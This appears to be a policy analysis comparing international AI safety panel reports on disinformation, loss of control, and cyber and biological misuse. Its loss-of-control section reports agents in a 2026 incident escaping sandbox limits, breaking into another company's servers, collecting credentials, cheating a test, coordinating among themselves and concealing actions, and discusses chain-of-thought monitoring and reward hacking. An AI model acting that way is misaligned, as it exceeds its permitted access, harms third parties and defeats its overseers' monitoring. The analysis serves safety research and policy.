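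The panels also make different kinds of claim. Researchers can test whether something is "not yet widespread" by counting how often it occurs today, but "erosion" is a slow process, and showing it would require years of surveys on whether people can still agree on basic facts. The UN Panel presents no such survey data. It defines "epistemic erosion" as the gradual loss of a society's ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, citing a 2019 law review article. Because the article predates ChatGPT, it cannot show that AI chatbots have since caused any erosion.

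Bengio and colleagues express a weaker form of this concern, writing that manipulative content "could erode public trust". The UN Panel writes in one place that AI "can erode" shared reality and in another that AI-facilitated disinformation "is undermining" the information ecosystem. Only the first wording fits the available evidence. Governments should therefore treat large-scale erosion of trust and shared reality as a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured.

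### Watermarks, detectors and rules on design

One remedy the panels discuss is watermarking, in which a developer's system embeds a machine-readable signal in the content it generates. Software can later detect this signal and identify the content as AI-made. Skilled users can remove watermarks or make the detection software give wrong results, and the method is weakest for open-weight models.

Another approach is to mark authentic material. A camera can attach a digital signature to a recording, along with a record of where it came from. This is more promising against the liar's dividend, because a minister would find it harder to dismiss a signed recording as fake. But for many years most genuine recordings will come from devices without signatures, and people may wrongly treat those as suspect. Developers could also keep logs of everything their models produce and compare doubtful content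 with them. Bengio and colleagues note that such logs are hard to scale, can be evaded and threaten users' privacy. They see more promise in combining several methods, so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses.

Detection software looks for statistical traces of AI in content that carries no identifying mark. It performs about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the outdated benchmarks developers usually test it on. The 2025 edition also reported that seven popular text detectors tended to mistake the work of non-native English writers for AI output, so a platform that relied on them could wrongly silence those writers.

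Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. It would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine videos, so only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. A platform could use such a detector to choose videos for human review, but it should not automatically delete the videos it flags.

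Labels offer limited protection against AI-generated disinformation. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so they still missed more than three-quarters of them. Labelling content as AI-generated has also not been shown to make it less persuasive. This is consistent with the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which participants changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Watermarks and labels show where content came from, which users already know when a chatbot openly argues for a candidate. There is also little evidence that teaching people about AI protects them, since those who know more about it or use it often are just as easy to deceive.

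These limits strengthen the UN Panel's case for moving from content moderation to rules on system design, including how systems target and amplify messages. The experiments give some support to this idea, because two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which shows that developers' choices affect how persuasive a system is. Few governments have made this shift. An OECD assessment of 23 countries, cited by the Panel, found that national strategies against disinformation are still the exception and that most existing frameworks take no account of research on persuasion.

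However, design rules for large developers would not stop someone from training a persuasive model privately. The same experiments showed that extra training could make a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Rules for social media platforms would have more effect, because even a privately trained model needs a way to reach an audience.

Lawmakers would also have to define what they want to prevent. Researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the most effective technique in the experiments was to offer many relevant facts, as good teachers and doctors also do. Limiting the length and speed of replies might remove AI's advantage over expert persuaders, but it would make chatbots less useful for almost everything else. Training models to tell the truth requires someone to decide what is true, and it can reward deception that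 is harder to detect.

Accuracy is a better target for regulation than persuasiveness. Outsiders can check factual claims more easily than they can judge whether an argument is manipulative, and the 2025 experiments suggest that developers can make a model more accurate without making it less convincing. A government could require developers to publish error rates for political conversations, measured with prompts that push the model to persuade. Neither panel proposes this, and it would not address synthetic consensus, where every statement may be true. To address that, those running a consultation or platform would need to establish that each participant is a separate person, which is difficult without removing the anonymity that some people need to speak freely.

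## Loss of control over AI systems

Researchers can already document harm from bias and disinformation, even where they cannot measure its full extent. Loss of control is harder to study because experts have not agreed on what counts as one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, people had arguably lost control of them under the UN Panel's definition, but not under the Safety Report's.

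### Narrow and wide definitions

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a stricter version of this definition for planning emergency responses, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a system that staff can switch off the next morning, regardless of what it did before then.

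In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition includes temporary failures, since it sets no condition about recovery. The word "reliably" lowers the threshold further, because it includes agents that people can usually stop, such as one that obeys 95 of every 100 commands to stop.

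| Event | UN Panel's definition | 2026 Safety Report's definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores a command to stop, and its user closes the program | Only if it happens often enough to make control unreliable | No |
| Agents evade a company's restrictions for weeks, until staff shut them down | Yes | No |
| Copies of an agent spread to computers in many countries, and removing them costs billions | Yes | Yes |
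| Nobody can ever switch the system off | Yes | Yes |

The second row roughly describes what happened at OpenAI. Yet the UN Panel does not consistently apply its own definition. On the brief's web page, the Panel calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, which suggests that control was not yet lost. It also uses "severe loss of control" for the worse outcomes whose probability it declines to estimate. Those outcomes are closer to what the Safety Report means by "loss of control".

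Other definitions are similarly divided. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the UN Panel's wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the Safety Report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in research on AI or in other safety-critical industries. California's SB 53 nevertheless includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI are expected to identify, respond to and report.

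The wide definition is more useful for incident reporting. Aviation authorities learn from near misses as well as crashes, and a regulator that heard only about irreversible cases would learn of them too late to prevent them. An emergency plan needs the narrow definition, because a crisis team that had to respond whenever an agent failed to follow instructions would soon be overwhelmed.

None of these definitions requires harm to anyone. Bengio noted in the 2024 interim report that even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic. But some experts take seriously the possibility that it could lead to human extinction.

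### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that was comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release. The first known message from one agent to others dates from 12 May.

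In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities with a very difficult cybersecurity test. Agents that could not solve their tasks began searching other companies' systems for the answers. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of servers there, collected passwords and other credentials, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

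The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that investigators had counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Early accounts had assumed that one or two agents were responsible.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert about unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It stopped the test runs, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. The agents had gained nothing in the test. Most already had the answer they needed, but they continued because the published version of the test included a second check that OpenAI's version lacked.

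The UN Panel infers that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones, which may be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

The Panel had no direct access to the events. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of these investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and state that the company redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their investigation covered only 26 June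 to 13 July. Governments therefore have to rely mostly on the company's account of the first six weeks of the agents' activity and the last, in which agents reached OpenAI's research cluster.

### A misaligned goal

In the UN Panel's press release, Bengio says the incident combined three conditions that researchers had feared could lead to people losing control of an AI system. The agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. In the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio had named only two requirements. A system needed capabilities that would let it undermine human control, and it had to use them, either because someone had designed it to or because of a technical fault. Treating the environment as a separate condition is useful because a developer can change an agent's permissions much faster than retrain a model.

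The three conditions describe only one way to lose control. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, even if the systems' goals were not faulty.

Misaligned goals can result from ordinary training. Developers cannot write their intentions directly into a model, so they reward outputs that score well on some measure. If the measure does not fully match their intentions, a model can get more reward by exploiting the difference, and training then strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a well-known example from about ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

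OpenAI found a more serious version when it reviewed the training of its research model. An agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Attempts to find hidden files or probe the system's limits became more common over one training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes rewarding this behaviour may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the cybersecurity test.

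In laboratory experiments, some AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which shows that a model can put a task ahead of an instruction. Researchers usually design these experiments to create that conflict, so the results do not measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

Evidence from outside such experiments is growing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped restrictions to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate how often such incidents occur without knowing how many times the companies ran their agents.

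The Hugging Face breach falls somewhere between an experiment and normal use. The intrusion was real, and Bengio stresses that it happened in "a real system, not a laboratory". But the agents were being tested without many of the safeguards that OpenAI includes in the versions its customers use. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same test and found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold.

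Such a reduction is large, but the number of runs matters too:

expected violations = number of runs × violations per run

Suppose that safeguards cut the rate of serious violations from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A company with 10 million runs a day would still expect 100 serious violations daily. These rates are invented to illustrate why a government would need to know both the rate and the scale of use.

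The agents also behaved differently from one another, so the phrase "a misaligned goal" oversimplifies what happened. Some described the activity as hacking and stopped taking part. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that agents were adopting goals from one another. Tests that examine one agent at a time could miss this.

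Philosophers disagree about whether such goals belong to the agents. Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents, unlike rocks or glaciers, have purposes, but that people impose them from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He sees only "tiny hints" of this in AI so far. On this view, the UN Panel's warning that training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own" is too strong, since the agents at OpenAI were pursuing success in a test that OpenAI had set. Hugging Face would have suffered the same breach either way, so the practical danger does not depend on whether the goal belonged to the agents or came from their training.

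### The capability to pursue it

In January 2025, Bengio wrote that AI systems would need capabilities "significantly surpassing" those of the time to undermine human control in the scenarios experts usually discuss. Researchers had seen only modest progress towards these capabilities since May 2024. By August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* listed several abilities that researchers were tracking as early signs, including a system's ability to copy itself without human help, resist shutdown and improve its own scaffolding. It also recommended studying propensities, meaning how often and why a system uses such abilities, because a model that can resist shutdown may never do so.

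The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that AI agents can work together to compromise computer systems. They did so at two technology companies, partly by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. OpenAI says this collaboration took their abilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved. A test on one agent may therefore be a poor guide to what hundreds can do together.

The incident is much weaker evidence that agents could stay out of human control for long. OpenAI describes agents trying to pass a test, and does not describe them copying themselves to outside computers to survive or resisting when staff ended the runs. They were also badly coordinated at times, and some disrupted others' work and ignored requests to pause. The agents were capable of a serious cyberattack, but the incident does not show that they could bring about the scenarios in the Safety Report.

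### An environment that allows it

Laboratory studies provide little evidence about this condition because the researchers build the environment themselves. The evidence has to come from real organisations, and OpenAI's account is unusually detailed on this point.

OpenAI normally monitors many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents with software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company was not running this software on the tests involved in the incident. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

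People also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the technical fault, and testing resumed.

The test gave the agents little opportunity to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from these 198. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising an impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

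### How the panels' judgement changed

Bengio led or co-led work on all five panel assessments, so the differences between them do not reflect a dispute between rival groups of experts.

| Date | Publication | Judgement on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim Safety Report | Hypothetical, not shown by current systems; researchers divided |
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report | Opinions range from implausible to likely |
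| February 2026 | Second full Safety Report | Current systems lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
| July 2026 | UN Preliminary Report | No scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions |
| September 2026 | UN thematic brief | All three conditions met in one incident |

In 2024, Bengio reported that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, though the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. Other researchers argued that there had been little progress towards systems that could pose such a risk. Bengio warned that expert opinion could offer guidance where research was scarce but could not replace it. The 2025 edition of the report also described a middle group, who considered the risk modest but worth attention because the consequences could be so severe.

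The panels answered different questions, so the table may give a false impression of steadily rising alarm. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged whether current systems could cause a loss of control that people could not easily reverse. In July, the UN Panel asked whether anyone could guarantee that agents would obey. The Sociable quotes the Panel's finding that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation, reported this as a warning that there was no scientific guarantee of AI remaining under human control. Rudaw's wording is broader than the Panel's statement about agents violating instructions, since an agent can disobey and still be easy to switch off.

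The lack of a guarantee is a fairly weak finding on its own, because engineers cannot guarantee that most large computer programs are free of serious faults. The Panel's stronger point was that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating.

The September brief describes a single case. Its finding that the three conditions came together does not contradict February's statement about capabilities, because people never lost the ability to regain control of the agents. But the evidence about agents' abilities and conduct had changed by then. In February, an attack on another company by hundreds of cooperating agents was still a hypothetical example.

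The timing also shows how much the panels depend on what companies disclose. When the UN Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for seven weeks. The public did not learn of the breach until more than two weeks later.

### Corporate failure or misaligned machines

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the UN Panel presented a company's failure as puzzling machine behavior. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the Panel should have asked more about who built the system and what incentives its builders had to secure it. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about the Panel's definition of AI.

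Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel's language. The Panel notes in its brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it then compares agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology, and suggests that some "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to help the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that a chain of thought only reflects what text is plausible given the training data and the context. Describing the agents as if they had motives can make OpenAI seem less responsible for their behaviour and its models seem more impressive.

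The UN Panel concedes much of the argument about security. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. In its note on language, the Panel also attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. OpenAI has admitted that its usual monitors were not running, which supports this interpretation.

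The Panel gives two main reasons for going further. First, current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The Hugging Face incident was one example, and before that breach became public, agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Second, safeguards designed today may not work against future agents that understand them and can plan around them.

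These reasons justify studying how training shapes goals, but they do not support the claim in the Panel's press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". OpenAI had left some of its strongest safeguards switched off, so the incident is a poor test of whether they work. The claim would be more convincing if the agents had defeated all the safeguards.

The two sides are closer on goals than their language suggests. Tucker and colleagues describe a system that takes harmful shortcuts because its developer rewarded results and closed off legitimate options. This closely resembles reward hacking, which the Panel treats as a source of misalignment. A system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still act in ways its developer did not want. Calling this misalignment does not excuse the developer, just as finding a design flaw in a car does not excuse the manufacturer.

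A chain of thought can help predict what an agent will do, whether or not there is a mind behind it, though the critics are right that readers should not treat it as a confession. OpenAI's monitors rely on this predictive value, and the company found them very effective at flagging activity related to the incident when it ran them afterwards. Investigators can use the text as evidence of likely behaviour without concluding that an agent was willing to make a sacrifice.

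The deeper disagreement is about remedies. Tucker and colleagues think that legal liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. This argument is strong because a government can hold a company responsible for a breach while experts still disagree about extinction. The Panel agrees that liability can make those responsible pay some of the costs, but it sees difficulties in proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company to pay.

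Courts have long dealt with the first two problems in other technical fields, and a claimant would want to show that a developer ran a dangerous test without the usual monitors. The third is more serious because compensation cannot undo a permanent loss of control. Liability therefore works best for the smaller incidents that only the wide definition covers. Even for those incidents, courts need technical research to decide what a careful developer would have done. The Panel's review of other high-risk industries, which use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection, is more relevant to that question than the critics acknowledge.

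### How likely a severe loss of control is

The September brief says some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others dismiss these outcomes as highly unlikely. It states that no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists. Arvind Narayanan is among the sceptics.

Sceptics can find support in the Hugging Face incident. The agents wasted days on a check that did not exist, interfered with one another and stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. Ordinary security measures would probably have caught them earlier. People who are more worried can reply that the agents were active for more than two months before OpenAI understood what was happening, and that later models will make fewer mistakes.

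The three conditions help to locate the disagreement. The chance of losing control by this route can be written as:

P(loss) = P(goal) × P(capability, given the goal) × P(environment, given both)

If each factor were 10%, the probability of a severe outcome would be one in 1,000. But the factors are linked, because a more capable agent is also better at finding weaknesses in its environment. If capability raised the last factor from 10% to 50%, the probability would be one in 200. Nobody has reliable values for any of these factors, but the calculation shows that the risk depends heavily on whether safeguards improve as quickly as the agents they are supposed to contain. The UN Panel finds that safeguards are currently improving more slowly.

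Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same difficult tasks, some of them impossible, in a well-secured environment with every monitor running. The models would have an acceptable way to report that a task could not be done. For each model, the researchers would record how many runs in 1,000 led to serious violations and how many of those the monitors caught. If the problem is mainly poor security and badly designed tests, violations should become rare and stay rare as models improve. If the UN Panel's deeper concern is justified, more capable models should break the rules more often, or the monitors should catch a smaller share of the violations, even though the company has done everything it was supposed to.

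Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so test results would need to be compared with records from real use. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones. The logs would be far more informative if they also included the total number of runs.

OpenAI has since made some of this comparison possible by requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. If a second breach of similar scale happened with those monitors running, it would be much stronger evidence for the Panel's view than the first.

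If an agent kept operating on outside computers after its developer had made a serious effort to stop it, February's judgement that AI systems lack the capabilities needed for severe scenarios would no longer hold. The absence of such a case is only modest evidence for sceptics of these scenarios today, because agents with these abilities are new. It will become stronger evidence if companies run much more capable agents for years and can still stop them every time.

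## Cyber and biological misuse, and deciding before the evidence is complete

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, malicious use of AI starts with a person who intends harm. The evidence is much better for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical weapons. Criminals and states already use AI to attack computer systems, and investigators can study the traces they leave. Neither panel describes a biological or chemical attack that AI made possible, so developers and governments have to judge that risk from tests and expert opinion.

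### Cyberattacks

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using general-purpose AI. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools to people with little skill, and government-linked groups used commercial models to analyse published software flaws. In November 2025, one AI developer reported an intrusion in which its models had done 80–90% of the work and people had stepped in only for critical decisions.

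It was much less clear whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging overall. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock an organisation's data and demand payment, rose 87% in a year among industrial organisations, but Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had probably played a secondary part. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing, which relies heavily on convincing text to trick people into giving up passwords. Better detection may also explain some of the recorded increase in attacks.

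According to the executive summary of their report, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) "present in real software". The chapter on cyberattacks adds that the organisers of the competition, the AI Cyber Challenge run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had planted these flaws. Planting flaws makes it possible to calculate a percentage, since nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains. But the result does not show that the system would find three-quarters of the flaws in a bank's software. The system also found some flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence that it would be useful outside a contest.

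Other results were less impressive. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a competition for secondary school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. AI systems tended to lose track during long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack by itself. The Hugging Face breach made that conclusion out of date within six months.

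### The restricted release of Mythos

By April 2026, a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities had become a reason to withhold it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced preview models found many previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

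Developers gave access to these models only to a selected group of organisations, which could look for flaws in widely used software and repair them before attackers had similar tools. In one early result, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The UN Panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but the increase was larger by its own figures, to between 14 and 21 times the 2025 monthly rate.

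This is good evidence that AI can help defenders, though a repair only protects people who install it. Organisations outside the selected group also had to rely on others to find the flaws in their software. The UN Panel notes that such capabilities are unevenly distributed and that developers play a decisive role, setting their own thresholds for restricting a model without external verification. In this case, a private company's choice of partners affected the security of hospitals and ministries that had no say in it.

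The restriction also gives defenders only limited time. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap has not widened, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities like those of Mythos from about spring 2027, and no single government can stop open-weight models from spreading across borders.

It is still uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Bengio and colleagues point out that a power company needs assurance that an AI security tool is reliable before using it, while a criminal can try one without that assurance. Blocking all requests related to hacking would not solve this problem, because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers.

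### What developers knew about biological and chemical risks

In 2025, several developers had to decide whether to release models that might help someone make a biological weapon. They knew the models had extensive relevant knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models matched or exceeded experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

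The developers did not know how much this knowledge would help a novice in practice. A person with good advice still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts think these barriers remain high. Others point out that AI can explain some of the practical skills that people usually learn only in a laboratory.

The most direct way to settle the question is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with AI to how well they do it with the internet alone. Early studies found little or no effect, and the differences were generally not statistically significant. A later Anthropic study found that a model without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help. But all these studies had limitations. Some had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested soon became outdated.

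Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be a more realistic experiment, but it could break national laws and international treaties, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments may know more, but much of the relevant information is classified. In July 2026, the UN Panel wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk was still "poorly understood".

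### What acting on "cannot rule out" costs

Three leading developers chose to take precautions:

| Developer | Model | Reason for extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that further tests would show dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, later GPT-5 Thinking | Precaution, without "definitive evidence" of the capability |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early-warning threshold for chemical and biological risk |

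The safeguards included filters that check users' requests and the models' answers for weapons-related content. The companies still released all the models, so they restricted one subject without giving up a product.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak statement about the danger, because tests are poor at showing that a model lacks an ability. As models learn more biology, it will also become harder to rule out that they could help novices, so a precaution adopted for this reason may never be lifted.

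Safeguards against misuse can hinder legitimate research. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses can also refuse a scientist working on a vaccine. Developers can instead remove hazardous material from the training data, which is harder for users to undo but may make the model less able to do useful science. Bengio and colleagues describe these drawbacks but don't quantify them, so governments know little about how many legitimate requests the filters refuse or how much research they delay.

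The precautions were still reasonable on the evidence of 2025, because the possible harm was very large and the companies could loosen a filter within days if better studies showed it was unnecessary. The same evidence would have been a much weaker argument for banning the models, and a ban would also have deprived people of all the models' other uses.

### The dilemma as a calculation

A simple calculation shows when the evidence dilemma favours acting early and when it favours waiting. It uses five quantities:

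- p is the chance that the risk is real.
- H is the harm if it is real and nobody acts.
- e is the share of that harm a measure prevents.
- C is the cost of the measure.
- q is the chance that, if the risk is real, proof arrives in time to act.

A government that acts now always pays C. If the risk is real, it also suffers the harm that the measure fails to prevent:

expected cost of acting = C + p(1−e)H

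A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real. If the risk is real and proof arrives in time, it adopts the measure then, and pays C plus the remaining harm. If proof does not arrive in time, it suffers the full harm:

expected cost of waiting = pq[C + (1−e)H] + p(1−q)H

Acting is cheaper than waiting when:

p(1−q)eH > C(1−pq)

The left side is the harm that early action can be expected to prevent and later action cannot. The right side is the expected extra spending from acting early. Suppose p is 0.05, H is 100, e is 0.4 and C is 1, in any unit of cost:

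| | Proof probably too late (q = 0.2) | Proof probably in time (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Right side | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Expected cost of acting | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 4.61 | 3.44 |
| Better choice | Act now | Wait |

In both cases the risk has only a 5% chance of being real. The better choice changes at a q of about 0.51, so two governments could agree about the danger but disagree about what to do because they expect the evidence to arrive at different speeds.

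The chance that the risk is real, p, also matters. Acting is better when p is above about 3% if q is 0.2, or above about 11% if q is 0.8. If p is below 2.5%, waiting is better even if proof would never arrive in time, because the measure costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

The calculation leaves out measures that are hard to undo. A law can create an agency, compliance businesses and companies that profit from keeping competitors out, all of which have reasons to defend the law after the original concern has disappeared. Suppose this adds a cost L whenever the risk turns out not to be real. The right side then becomes C(1−pq) + (1−p)L. With q at 0.2, an L of about 0.64, which is less than the cost of the measure itself, is enough to make waiting better.

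Some harms are also irreversible, and an average may not show how bad the worst case is. A government may reasonably accept greater losses than the formula suggests to avoid a pandemic. The formula also doesn't account for who bears those losses, which matters if patients lose useful research while everyone shares the protection.

Governments can also change q. In the example, a government that expects proof to come too late does best by acting, at an expected cost of 4.00. If research and reporting raised q from 0.2 to 0.8, it could wait at an expected cost of 3.44. Better evidence would be worth up to 0.56, more than half the cost of the measure.

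### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The disagreement about AI legislation is partly about these quantities. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had argued that there was little scientific evidence for the mass-casualty harms the bill was meant to prevent.

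*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar arguments, then criticises them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, think estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors would demand strong evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily.

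These critics have good reasons to worry about speculation. People can imagine a disaster from almost any technology, and a rule aimed at an imagined danger may miss the real one. A number such as p = 0.05 can also make a guess look like a measurement. But waiting also depends on a guess. In the example, a government that waits when q is 0.2 is acting as if p were below about 0.03.

Marginal risk, which can be measured with an uplift study, is a useful test for a single model but works less well for a long series of models. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 5% over the one before, each increase might seem acceptable, but together they would raise the risk by 63%.

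Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard of proof favours risks that are easy to measure and lets companies benefit from information they keep to themselves, though they do not object to evidence itself. They also warn that a good record can mislead, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986.

One historical argument for acting before the evidence is complete is that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. This history is a good warning about the motives behind such demands, but it is a weaker guide to AI risks. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing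 existing evidence, whereas much of the important evidence on biological misuse of AI does not exist yet.

Casper and colleagues also found that the article led by Bommasani did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its authors. This is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. The same concern applies to the evidence that reaches officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American regulators, describes "information capture", in which companies gain influence over a decision through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. It distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the choice to a policy they support, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens the range of options.

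The two sides are closer than the argument over SB 1047 suggests. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all helped to write the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan advised on it. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules. Their opponents could accept many of these, since a duty to disclose test results commits a government to much less than a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position by counting prediction and analysis as evidence, along with observed harm. Governments already treat floods and nuclear accidents this way, although engineers in those fields have far more data for their predictions.

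### If-then commitments

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a specified action if a model reaches a specified level of capability. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a commitment, because it requires little of the developer until a model reaches the threshold.

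These commitments are central to the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues compared them, and the versions in force at the end of that year differed considerably:

| Company | If a model... | Then the company will... |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | could amplify existing routes to severe harm | require safeguards and security controls |
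| OpenAI | could create unprecedented routes to severe harm | halt development until safeguards meet a higher standard |
| Anthropic | substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | apply stricter deployment or security standards |
| Meta | reaches its "high" risk threshold | not release it |
| Meta | reaches its "critical" risk threshold | stop development |

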